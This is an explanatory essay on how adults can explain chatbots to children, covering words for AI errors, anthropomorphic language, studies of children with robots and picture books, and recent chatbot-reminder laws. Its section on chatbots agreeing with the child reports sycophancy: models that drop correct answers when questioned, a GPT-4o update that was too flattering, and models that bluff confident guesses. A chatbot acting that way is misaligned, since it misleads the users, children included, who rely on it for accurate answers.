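The game can still show children that AI's limits change if they compare an old model with a new one. A teacher looking for a mistake that a current model still makes would do better to try questions about pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

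### Lies, hallucinations and guesses

The word an adult uses for a wrong answer also suggests why the machine got it wrong and what to do about it. The table compares five common words. Its entries come from the ordinary meanings of the words, not from experiments with children.

| Word | What it implies about intent | What a child may do next | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinates | No intent; its senses have gone wrong | Wait for it to recover | Suggests a passing illness |
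| Lies | It knows the truth and hides it | Stop believing it, or try to make it confess | Leads her to reject right answers |
| Makes things up | Unclear; storytellers do it on purpose | Check whether the thing exists | Fits an invented book better than a wrong sum |
| Guesses | No wish to deceive; it lacks the answer | Look for the answer elsewhere | Suggests that it will sound unsure |
| Makes mistakes | No intent; anyone can slip | Correct it and carry on | Doesn't say which answers to check |

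"Hallucinates" is the standard technical term, but Kalai and colleagues point out that what the model does has little in common with human hallucination. A younger child probably won't know the word, and an older one may connect it with drugs or illness. "Lies" is worse for everyday errors, because it shifts attention from the wrong answer to the machine's character.

The word "guesses" fits the scoring explanation best, as long as the adult says when the guessing happens. "It guesses" on its own could make a child think that every answer is luck, as the two puzzle players did. It is more accurate to say, "When it doesn't know, it often guesses, and the guess sounds just like a fact." Kalai and colleagues also compare models to students who bluff in written exams, and note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn".

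Researchers have found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is right, and Gemini 4 Carbon declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Adults should therefore avoid telling children that a chatbot can never detect when it is guessing. But a child can't see those signals, and many models guess anyway.

### A general warning or a specific one

Many chatbot apps display a warning that AI can make mistakes. It applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a child choose which ones to check.

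Suppose a chatbot answers 80 questions about well-known facts and gets 1 wrong, then answers 20 about obscure facts and gets 8 wrong (the figures are invented). A child has time to check 20 of the 100 answers. If she knows only that the chatbot makes mistakes and picks answers at random, she will find about 2 of the 9 errors on average. If she knows that errors are more common in answers about obscure facts and checks those, she will find 8. She will also have good reason to accept the other 80 answers, since only 1 of them is wrong.

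The best specific warnings describe a cause of mistakes that is likely to last. "Be careful with exact details that few people have written about" follows from the birthday argument, and covers dates, book titles and facts about people who aren't famous. "Be careful when it counts things in a picture" is well supported now but may go out of date. "It's bad at maths" is already out of date, at least for ordinary school arithmetic.

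A specific warning can still fail because the child may not realise that a fact is obscure. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars easily spotted ChatGPT's errors on those subjects, but children tended to trust it too much on unfamiliar ones. They also describe how eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14) researching prophets wrote down an AI-generated claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts. A useful question for a child to ask is "Would lots of people have written about this?"

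She may also assume that anything the warning doesn't cover is safe. Dangol and colleagues raise a similar concern about a design they suggest, in which a chatbot marks confident answers in green and uncertain ones in orange. Children could take green to mean "always correct", so the researchers recommend also teaching them how to check answers.

### When the chatbot agrees with the child

Errors can also be more common when the child has already said what she thinks. If she writes, "My essay says Phobos is bigger than our Moon, and that's right, isn't it?", the model may agree, although Phobos is far smaller. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. One likely cause is that part of post-training rewards answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right.

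Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that chatbots often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely questioned it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Current models may well correct the mistake about Phobos, but they are less likely to correct a false belief about something less familiar.

"Are you sure?" is a poor test because it can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A child who thinks the change shows the first answer was a mistake will then believe the wrong answer. She should ask the question without including her own answer, as in "Which is bigger, Phobos or our Moon?"

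She can also ask it again in two new conversations. If the answers contradict each other, as the three birthdays did, at least one is wrong and she needs another source. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the model is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time, although there is only one.

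## Whether to say that it thinks, knows and wants

The sentence "When it doesn't know, it often guesses" helps a child predict a chatbot's mistakes, but some educators would object because it credits a machine with knowledge. They worry that words such as "knows", "thinks" and "wants" lead children to treat a program as a person. Philosophers were already arguing about these words when computers began to play chess well, and science teachers have a similar argument about using such words for atoms.

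### Predicting a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. She could trace the electricity through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. She could follow the program's instructions step by step, but the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to do this. Her best hope is to treat the machine like a sensible opponent. She assumes that it has information about where the pieces are and that its goal is checkmate, and she works out the best move for a player with that information and goal. For example, she expects it to take her queen if she leaves the piece unprotected.

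Dennett called this approach the intentional stance and argued that its predictions are enough to justify it. The player will expect the same move whether she talks about the computer's "beliefs" or its "information". She doesn't need a view on whether the computer is conscious, and she can drop the stance whenever another one works better. For example, someone repairing a computer that has come unplugged doesn't need to consider its beliefs. Dennett applied the same reasoning to imaginary creatures on another planet and called it "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it doesn't assume that they share any peculiarly human feelings or attitudes.

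The predictions fail where the machine is badly designed, because the player has assumed that it plays well. Dennett suggests starting with a high opinion of the machine and lowering it wherever its play reveals a flaw. A chess player can do this quickly, since a blunder shows on the board. A child who asks a chatbot about something she doesn't know may never find out that the answer was wrong, so she can keep her high opinion of it much longer than she should.

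A child who hears that a chatbot "knows its times tables" can expect it to multiply correctly, and she can check whether it does. If she hears only that it predicts the next word, she learns about its design but not whether it will get her long division right.

### The case for neutral words

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education* (2023) argues against using such words with pupils. The foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, was then preparing AI lessons for 11- to 14-year-olds. It extended the advice in a 2025 summary for teachers, *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students’ mental models of AI*. The table gives the main replacements.

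| Instead of | The foundation suggests |
|---|---|
| It listens | It records |
| It understands | It processes, or analyses |
| It creates | It generates |
| An AI | An AI system, application or model |
| The AI system learns | AI developers trained the system to … |

The foundation's main reason is that words normally used for people suggest human abilities. A pupil who believes that a system thinks may then assume it has emotions, intentions and a moral character. The summary also warns that pupils may defer to a system that seems smarter than they are, become emotionally attached to it, or see it as magic and lose interest in how it works. Naming the developers is meant to remind pupils that people design these systems and decide how to use them.

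Little of this rests on evidence from children. The summary cites work on three AI ethics courses for middle-school pupils for its claim about emotional attachment, and a paper on teaching machine learning in schools for its claim about the loss of curiosity. Its source for the claim about deference is a study of consumers, and several other sources are theoretical. It cites no experiment comparing the beliefs of two groups of children who heard a chatbot described in different words. The 2023 post has no data from children either, and it introduces the expected benefits with "if we are correct in our approach".

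Research with children supports the worry about deference more strongly than the worry about feelings. In the robot experiments, describing a robot as having a mind made older children more willing to believe what the robot said. But far more of the Scottish pupils described a smart speaker as smart than said it had feelings, so many children don't automatically conclude that a smart device has feelings.

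### When the neutral word is the misleading one

The 2025 summary includes a sample description of a large language model, written without human-like verbs. According to this description, the system breaks a prompt into smaller pieces and "compares it to a vast dataset of text". The model makes no such comparison when it answers, and a child who believes the description will picture the chatbot as a database. The sentence "It knows a lot about space, but it sometimes makes things up" has two human-like verbs but would lead her to better predictions.

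"Records" can mislead in a similar way. In the summary's example, a phrase such as "Hey Google" activates a smart speaker, which then records the user's voice. A child could conclude that the microphone is off until someone says the phrase, but the speaker has to pick up sound continuously to detect it. She would learn more about her privacy from "It's always listening for its name," even though that sounds more human.

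Naming the developers can help or mislead, depending on what the sentence says they trained the model to do. "Developers trained it to answer questions" is true, but "Developers trained it to say that Mars has two moons" suggests that somebody wrote and checked that answer, a belief some children in the puzzle study already held. The rule against "an AI" is harder to judge, because it isn't clear how a child's predictions would differ after hearing "an AI system" instead.

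A complete ban would also be nearly impossible to follow. The foundation admits that its own staff still break the rule, and the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" break it too. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the chatbot as a speaker. Adults who ban "knows" will probably keep "says" and "answers", so they still need a way to decide which words do harm.

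### Atoms that want electrons

Chemistry pupils often say that an atom "wants" another electron. *The secret life of the chemical bond* (Taber and Watts, 1996) quotes Taber's interview with Jas, a student aged about 16, about a sodium atom. Jas agreed that the atom wanted to form compounds. As Taber offered her stronger and stronger wording, she also agreed that it enjoyed forming them and decided to do so "after due reflection". When he asked about a single-celled creature that swims away from acid, she said it acted on instinct, then said of the atom, "I think it just happens." A few minutes later she thought that a leftover sodium atom would probably be jealous of those that had reacted, but when Taber asked what feelings it had, she said it had none.

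Taber asked Jas leading questions, so the interview doesn't show what she would have said unprompted. It does show that a good student like Jas, who easily passed her end-of-year chemistry test a week later, can use "wants" without having decided whether she means it.

Taber and Watts distinguish two uses of such language. In the weak use, "wants" is a metaphor, and the student could put the idea another way if asked. They consider this a healthy stage towards talking about energy and forces, and cite classroom research in which pupils were three to four times as likely to be highly attentive when science talk was in human terms. In the strong use, the student takes the wanting as the explanation. A student who thinks sodium reacts with chlorine because it wants to has no reason to ask about electrical forces. Similarly, a child who thinks a chatbot said something "because it wanted to help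 me" might not ask how its training or her own wording affected the answer.

It is hard to tell which use a pupil has in mind. In *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking*, a later overview, Taber writes that learners often mean "wants" literally or get so used to it that they stop noticing what it implies. Zohar and Ginossar (1998) are less concerned about such wording in *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education*. They report that high-school students can accept a sentence about what a plant or animal wants without reasoning that way themselves. Students who used a biology textbook full of such sentences did not start using more of them, and said the wording helped them learn.

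Both of these studies concern teenagers. For *Anthropomorphism and Animism in Early Years Science*, Kallery and Psillos (2004) interviewed ten Greek teachers of children aged 4 to 6. Piaget had argued that young children take metaphors literally, and the teachers generally feared that human-like wording would confuse children this young. They used it anyway, sometimes without realising. Asked to classify 15 statements by the kind of wording they contained, nine of the ten got no more than three right. The teachers attributed their deliberate use of such wording to their limited knowledge of science and how to teach it.

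People also use such wording for reasons other than ignorance. In *Intentional water and tired wood* (2024), most primary teachers used it when explaining something to pupils but not to experts, so they presumably had another explanation available. An adult who tells a child that a chatbot "thinks" may likewise be simplifying what she knows, or she may be using the word because she doesn't understand what the chatbot does. She can find out which by trying to explain, in a sentence or two, what it does while it "thinks".

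The Raspberry Pi Foundation accepts that describing things in human terms can help in science lessons. Citing a 2024 study of elementary pupils by X. Tang and David Hammer, it argues that this is useful for a subject like the tides but may cause misconceptions about monkeys, because monkeys are much closer to having human intelligence. A child has plenty of reasons not to take it literally when she hears that the sea wants to reach the moon, but fewer when she hears that a chatbot wants something, because the chatbot answers in sentences and may tell her that it is happy to help.

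### Animals that feel proud

Experiments with picture books give the best evidence on whether human-like wording changes what young children believe. In *Do cavies talk?* by Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014), 70 children aged 3 to 5 listened to books about three unfamiliar animals: cavies (wild relatives of the guinea pig), oxpeckers and handfish. All the children saw realistic pictures, but half heard a factual text and half heard one in which, for instance, a mother cavy tucks her babies into bed and tells them not to be afraid. A second adult then showed each child a photograph of the real animal and asked questions such as "Do cavies talk?" and "Can handfish feel proud?" A second study, with other children, used pictures of the animals behaving like people.

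The table gives the share of human traits that children attributed to the real animals.

| Age | Realistic pictures, factual text | Realistic pictures, human-like text | Human-like pictures, factual text | Human-like pictures, human-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 68% | 46% | 62% |
| 4 | 44% | 60% | not tested | not tested |
| 5 | 37% | 60% | 44% | 71% |

The wording had more effect than the pictures. It changed what children believed about both behaviour and emotions, and the difference was largest at age 5. Another 18 five-year-olds who saw no book attributed 50% of the traits, which suggests that the factual book lowered the figure and the human-like books raised it, but neither change was statistically clear on its own.

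The Scientific American headline *When Animals Act Like People in Stories, Kids Can't Learn* is an overstatement. Even with human-like text and pictures, the 3-year-olds answered 75% of the factual questions correctly and the 5-year-olds 89%. With human-like pictures and factual text, the figures were 90% and 93%. With the human-like text, the children learned slightly fewer true facts, but they also picked up false ones.

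*The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* suggests that some false facts are hard to reject because they match a child's own experience. A child who cries when she is sad and sleeps with a blanket may find it plausible that an animal does too. A chatbot that "gets bored" or "tries its best" might seem plausible for the same reason.

In *Discovering the World of Viruses*, Menendez, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found no such harm in an experiment with 235 children aged 5 to 8. Parents read their children one of three picture books about COVID-19. One explained realistically how the virus enters the body and copies itself. Another gave the same explanation, but its virus had a face and limbs, wanted to make people sick and hoped to get into other people. The third showed only what a bystander could see, such as coughing. About a month later, children who had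 heard either of the first two books had learned equally well, and better than those who had heard the third. Those who had heard about the virus with wishes were also less afraid of viruses, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

The children were older than most of those who heard about the cavies, which may explain part of the difference. The book also described how the virus copies itself and how the immune system responds, so it never used the virus's wishes in place of an explanation. This is close to the weak use that Taber and Watts recommend. Other evidence is mixed. Menendez and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which human-like features improved learning, but also a study in which stories about what animals wanted encouraged children to think that species evolve because they wish to.

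Teachers can also teach a lesson about the wording. In *Analyzing Anthropomorphism* (Gomez-Zwiep and Straits, 2006), primary pupils compare fiction and non-fiction books about the same animal and examine the human-like descriptions. A class could similarly compare "the chatbot wants to help you" with "people trained the chatbot to give answers that people like", and discuss what each sentence would lead them to expect from the chatbot.

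### Whether a belief predicts a language model's answers

Dennett's argument works for a language model only if attributing beliefs to the model predicts its behavior well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this by asking nine models three kinds of question: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. There were 500 cases of each kind.

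For every case, the researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number or on a scale. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, most of them with stated rules or stakes. If a model behaves as if there is a 25% chance that a certain player is the werewolf, it should say yes when told to act if the chance is above 20%, and no when told to act only if it is above a third. It should also accept a bet that wins 4 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 otherwise, because the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. It should refuse the bet if the prize is only 2 points, because it would lose 0.25 points on average.

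If the model has something like a belief, a single number for each case should account for all of these answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They measured concordance, or how often the predictions put cases in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Strong models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. The weaker models' decisions also changed with the wording, and these models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

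The easiest way to find the number was to ask the model for a probability. For the best models, that one answer had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. In a further test, the researchers had two models reason about a case in writing several times, and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had already written. A chatbot may therefore express different "beliefs" to two children who ask it the same difficult question.

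The study predicted what a model would answer, not whether the answer was right. A model that consistently treated Phobos as larger than our Moon would score well. High concordance therefore gives a child no reason to believe a chatbot, although it is a reason to think that "believes" describes something regular in its behaviour. The questions all had two possible outcomes, and a statistical program fitted to hundreds of cases made the predictions, which is very different from a child guessing what her chatbot will do. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs, and that whatever produces the pattern may work differently from a human mind.

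### The best replies on each side

Critics can accept that the predictions work and still object to words like "thinks" and "knows". Freire and colleagues argue that good performance doesn't show which abilities produce it, and they want each ability described separately. They cite researchers who say that language models "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that suggesting otherwise is dangerous because people will misjudge the technology's limits.

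The objection is stronger for children than for philosophers. Dennett could adopt the intentional stance for a chess game and drop it afterwards, but the 5-year-olds who heard about the proud handfish applied the idea to a real fish. Unlike a sodium atom, a chatbot also seems to confirm the metaphor, because it writes "I think" and "I'd love to help". Freire and colleagues call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

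Defenders of these words can answer that people already use them without assuming a human mind. Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models to animals. We say that a dog believes its dinner is in the cupboard without claiming that its belief is just like ours. They would allow "knows", "believes" and "wants", which they think can be understood in a sense that requires little of the machine. They would be much more cautious about attributing consciousness to it.

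For an adult talking to a child, the defenders' best argument is the practical one that these words make explanations easier to follow. Without the word "know", "When it doesn't know, it often guesses" becomes something like "When there was little about a subject in its training text, the system still generates a likely answer." A 12-year-old could use that sentence, but a 6-year-old probably couldn't. It makes more sense to judge each word separately than to accept or ban them all, because the defenders' case is strongest for "knows" and the critics' case is strongest against words about feelings.

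### Five words, one at a time

The predictions below are what a child could reasonably infer from each word. Researchers would have to ask children to find out how many do.

If an adult says that a chatbot *knows* how many moons Mars has, a child will expect it to give the right answer however she words the question. A strong current model almost certainly will. She may also expect the chatbot to say where its knowledge ends, as people who know a subject usually can, but many models guess instead. And she may expect a chatbot that can name Phobos, one of the moons, to know how wide it is, though it is less certain to know this. An adult can therefore fairly say "it knows a lot about planets", but not "it knows everything". "It doesn't know anything" is no safer, because a child who believed it would reject the right answer about Mars.

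Children will come across *thinks* whatever adults decide, because some chatbots display "Thinking" while the model writes out its reasoning. A child who sees this will probably expect the answer to take longer and, if the question is hard, to be better. This is often true, though less so for questions about pictures. She may also imagine that the chatbot keeps thinking about her problem after she closes the app, but in an ordinary chat the model does no work on it between messages. "It's working it out" gives her the same useful expectations about the answer and is less likely to suggest that the chatbot keeps thinking while she is away.

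"Wants" worked well for the chess program because everyone knew its goal. With a chatbot, the child's prediction depends on which goal the adult names. From "It wants to help you", she can correctly expect it to attempt almost any question, but she may also expect it to correct a mistake in her essay, as a helpful teacher would, when it may agree with the mistake instead. "It wants to please you" prepares her for the agreement but may also make her worry about disappointing the machine. "People trained it to give answers that people like" prepares her equally well without that worry, so the Raspberry Pi Foundation's advice to name the people works best here. Smolin and Wilder's results don't support using "wants", because they studied beliefs and stated the payoffs in the prompts.

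Educational broadcasters disagree with the foundation about *understands*. PBS's *How Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Work* explains that a model guesses the next word but "has to understand the sentence" to do this well. A child who hears this will expect a chatbot to cope with bad spelling and to follow her when she asks "What about the other one?" after a question about Mars's moon Phobos. Current chatbots usually do both, but Alexa often could not in 2022. Hearing that a chatbot "processes" her words would not lead her to expect either ability, since a calculator also processes what someone types.

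The child may also expect a chatbot that understands a riddle to notice when somebody has changed it, but chatbots sometimes miss the change. Critics treat such failures as evidence that the chatbot understood nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, without noticing that the ark was Noah's. That reply may justify saying that a chatbot "understands", but the child still needs to know that chatbots make these slips.

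Telling a child that a chatbot "understands you" is riskier than saying that it "understands the question". Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus intercepts messages between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. Its replies are convincing until one depends on something on land that it has never seen. A chatbot is in a similar position when a child asks why her friend is angry with her. Telling her "It can usually work out what you're asking, but it only has what you've told it" gives her a reason to add details and to ask someone who knows them both.

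A child who is told that a machine *feels* can expect insults to hurt it, her absence to make it lonely and "I'm happy to help" to report real happiness. A wounded reply to an insult may seem to confirm this, but a chatbot could write the same words without feeling anything. Being told that it feels also doesn't help her predict whether its answer about Mars will be right. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, and the chance that it would exist by 2100 at 70%. Dennett's argument doesn't support saying that a machine feels, because it justifies talk of beliefs by the predictions they make possible and doesn't cover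 consciousness.

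## Telling children that the machine has no feelings

A child who has just read "I'm happy to help" may ask whether the chatbot likes her. Many adults would answer that it's only a machine and machines don't feel anything. Researchers have studied how this kind of answer affects children, but mostly with small humanoid robots that followed scripts rather than using language models.

### Showing children how a robot works

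The first attempts to explain to children that a robot is a machine did little to change how they saw it. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) summarise three of these attempts in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*. In one, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and colleagues let children play with a robot, then explained its technology and let them control it, but the children still felt that it was a companion. In another, children watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked, but still credited it with feelings and free will. In the third, Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to some children as a machine and to others as a friend. The two groups credited it with thought and emotion to a similar degree. Their gaze differed slightly, but the researchers found no difference in how they talked, how much they smiled or how polite they were.

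These explanations may have addressed a belief the children didn't hold. Wires and programmers are evidence that a robot isn't alive, which most school-age children already accept. But a child can know that people built a robot and still think it has a mind.

### Fourteen remarks in twelve minutes

Van Straten and colleagues therefore focused on what the robot lacked: intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, an identity of its own and an understanding of other people. At six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao. It asked for the child's name and favourite colour, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant controlled the robot remotely, and it said the same lines to every child.

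The experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. She talked to half of the children about what Nao lacked, and to the other half about something unrelated to robots. For example, after Nao asked about favourite colours, the first group heard that machines don't like or dislike anything, and the second heard that there are more colours than anyone could think of. The two scripts were almost the same length (512 and 514 words).

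The experimenter demonstrated some of her remarks. She had the child answer "pizza" to a question about food, and Nao couldn't reply properly because its computer held sentences only about fries and pancakes. Later she turned the robot to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless. Even this script used the language it was supposed to correct. The experimenter said that robots don't want anything, and a few minutes later said that Nao "wanted to point to you".

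Afterwards, another assistant asked each child how far various statements about Nao applied, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the statements were about | Average after unrelated remarks | Average after remarks on what Nao lacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 | −1.93 |
| Nao is like a person, not a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | −1.31 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | −1.16 |
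| Nao is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 | −0.85 |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | −0.44 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 | −0.14 |

All the differences except the one for closeness were statistically significant. But the largest ones partly measure whether children remembered what they had been told, because children who had just heard that robots can't think on their own then rated the statement "Nao can think for itself". The feeling of being with a person, which the experimenter's remarks addressed less directly, fell much less. The remarks seem to have changed what children said about Nao more than how it felt to be with the robot.

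The experiment measured closeness with statements such as "Nao is a friend" and "I feel comfortable around Nao". Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, animals and imaginary companions, so they may not need to think a robot is human-like to be fond of it. But the experiment doesn't prove that closeness stayed the same, because the scores are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.1. A fall of 0.4 would be nearly as large as the fall in trust.

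### When the robot says it about itself

In a later experiment, however, reported in *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the others did. The researchers linked both effects to how human-like the children thought the robot was, but they linked only the effect on closeness to how similar the children thought it was to themselves.

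Van Straten and colleagues deliberately did not have the robot explain its own limits. They expected children to find an adult more credible, and a robot that does so seems to have the self-awareness it is denying.

In another experiment, 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot once. The researchers varied whether the children knew that a person was operating it, and whether the robot described itself. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less independent and less human-like, but their trust in it and closeness to it did not change.

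The content of the explanation may account for part of this pattern. A child who learns that someone else is pressing the buttons finds out who controls the robot, but she can still imagine that it enjoys the game. Content can't explain why closeness fell in 2023 but not clearly in 2020, because both of those explanations covered psychological capacities. The 2023 experiment had nearly twice as many children, so it could better detect a modest fall. The speaker could matter as well. A child may find it easier to keep seeing the robot as a playmate when an adult interrupts to explain than when the robot itself says that it feels nothing. To test this, researchers would have to compare an adult and a robot saying the same words in one experiment.

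The way researchers ask also affects what they find. Kory Westlund and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, so their results would not show a change in a child who went from very sure to slightly sure that a robot has feelings, because the child would still say yes. Turkle and colleagues asked open questions. The researchers who showed children the programming interviewed them in groups, where one child's answer can influence the next.

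A child can enjoy a robot without adults pretending that it has feelings. According to the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten's thesis concluded that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limitations. The 2020 scores fit this conclusion, since even the children who heard 14 remarks about what Nao lacked rated their closeness to it at 3.75 out of 5.

### Trusting its honesty and trusting its facts

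The 2020 experiment measured children's trust in Nao's honesty and goodwill. Children rated whether they could trust Nao, whether it was honest and trustworthy, and whether it could keep one of their secrets. The researchers didn't ask them to accept or reject a fact, so the fall in trust doesn't show whether they would have become better at telling Nao's right answers from its wrong ones, which matters for over-reliance.

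The children might have believed Nao less whether its answers were right or wrong, as the experiments with differently described robots suggest. Van Straten and colleagues also suggest that the children may have felt Nao had kept something from them, because the experimenter revealed limits that the robot never mentioned. The demonstrations could also have had their own effect, because they made Nao look clumsy as well as unfeeling.

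Being careful with secrets around a chatbot is sensible because the company that runs it may store the conversation. A child who hears only that the machine has no feelings might decide that it is the safest listener she could have, since it can't laugh at her or be shocked.

An adult can't reuse the 2020 script for a chatbot either. The experimenter said that robots can only say what is in their computer, and that Nao couldn't react to whatever came into the child's mind. Both statements described Nao fairly, but a chatbot will easily reply to "pizza" and probably ask a follow-up question. If a child has learned that a machine has no feelings because it can't respond to whatever she says, the chatbot's reply will look like evidence that it has feelings.

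### Reminders on the screen

Many chatbots tell users that they are AI, and some laws now require this. The youngest users may not already know it. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* quotes a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". The Scottish survey showed that most older children already know.

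In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed the argument for repeating the reminder, which is that people who remember they are talking to a machine will depend on it less. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

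They argue that reminders could be harmful as well as useless. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell the whole school. Reminding them of this could lead them to confide more, which tends to strengthen attachment, so the reminder could encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent. Some users also take comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder may make a lonely user feel lonelier. In an interview for *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warned that reminding some vulnerable people that they can't reach their companion in this reality could increase their risk of suicidal thoughts.

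The first step of this argument has the best support. The later steps are plausible, but they combine findings about attachment, confiding and sadness, not results from a trial in which some users saw reminders and others didn't. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on the wording and timing of reminders. The robot experiments don't settle the matter. The 2023 result suggests that a machine's statements about itself can reduce closeness in children, but those children had just met the robot and hadn't spent months confiding in it.

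The Dutch experimenter also reminded children much more often, about once every 50 seconds, while the laws that set an interval allow three hours between reminders. Wording could matter too, because "You are talking to an AI" resembles the earlier explanations of a robot's machinery, while "It can't feel what you feel" is closer to the remarks that changed children's answers in 2020.

### What the laws require

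California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which is due to replace it where children are concerned. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it.

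The table compares the reminders in the two California laws and in New York's.

| Law | When the reminder rule applies | What operators must tell users |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Already in force by February 2026 | At least every three hours, all users: they are not talking to a human, and the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" |
| California, SB 243 | Until the end of 2026 | Known minors: they are talking to AI; then, at least every three hours, they should take a break and the chatbot is not human |
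| California, SB 1119 | From 1 July 2027 | Children: they are talking to AI, with periodic reminders in long conversations, in language and a format suited to a child |

The wording for SB 243 follows the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The final text of the newer law, given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, and the replacement rules don't start until July 2027. California therefore seems to require no timed reminders for children in the first half of 2027. Operators will still have to tell any user who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person that it is not human.

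A three-hour reminder would have reached few children, because many of the young users in the Aura records spent only seconds a day on chatbots. Lawmakers were presumably thinking of the heaviest users, though. From July 2027, default settings will also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them.

The new law pays much more attention to what the chatbot writes. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it from claiming to a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". They must do the same for expressions of romantic interest, claims to understand the child through a special relationship, excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This approach avoids some of the problems that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe, because a chatbot that never claims to have missed a child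 doesn't have to interrupt the child later, when they are sad, to correct that claim.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the rules to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as friends, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Other states may choose different wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

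### "Does it like me?"

The laws also differ on feelings. New York requires a denial, but only of *human* emotion. California will restrict claims to have emotions without requiring the chatbot to deny them. An adult answering a child can likewise deny that the chatbot has feelings or just avoid saying that it does.

In *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, written when GPT-4 and Bard were current, Luccioni and Marcus insist that these systems don't love anyone back and "aren't even a little bit sentient". The surveys of philosophers and AI researchers pointed the same way, but neither covers the models of late 2026, and researchers have no agreed test to settle the question. It is therefore fair to tell a child that the machine probably has no feelings, but false to say scientists have proved that it can't have them.

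Most of what a child wants to know doesn't depend on this dispute. She can expect a classmate who likes her to choose her over other children, think about her at the weekend and stand by her, but she can't expect any of this from a chatbot. It writes warmly to almost everyone because people trained it to, and it isn't waiting for her between messages. If it mentions her hamster Biscuit next week, the product has probably saved a note about him, using a feature that someone can switch off.

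An adult could tell a six-year-old, "It says friendly things to everybody. It doesn't miss you when you're not there, but I do." A child who believes this won't worry about leaving the chatbot alone at night, and won't think she has to be nice to it so it keeps liking her. If she asks whether it has feelings, "Not like yours" is short, and it is true whether or not the chatbot has feelings of some kind. A flat "no" would give her nearly the same expectations and wouldn't be a serious mistake, but the adult may have to take it back if the evidence changes.

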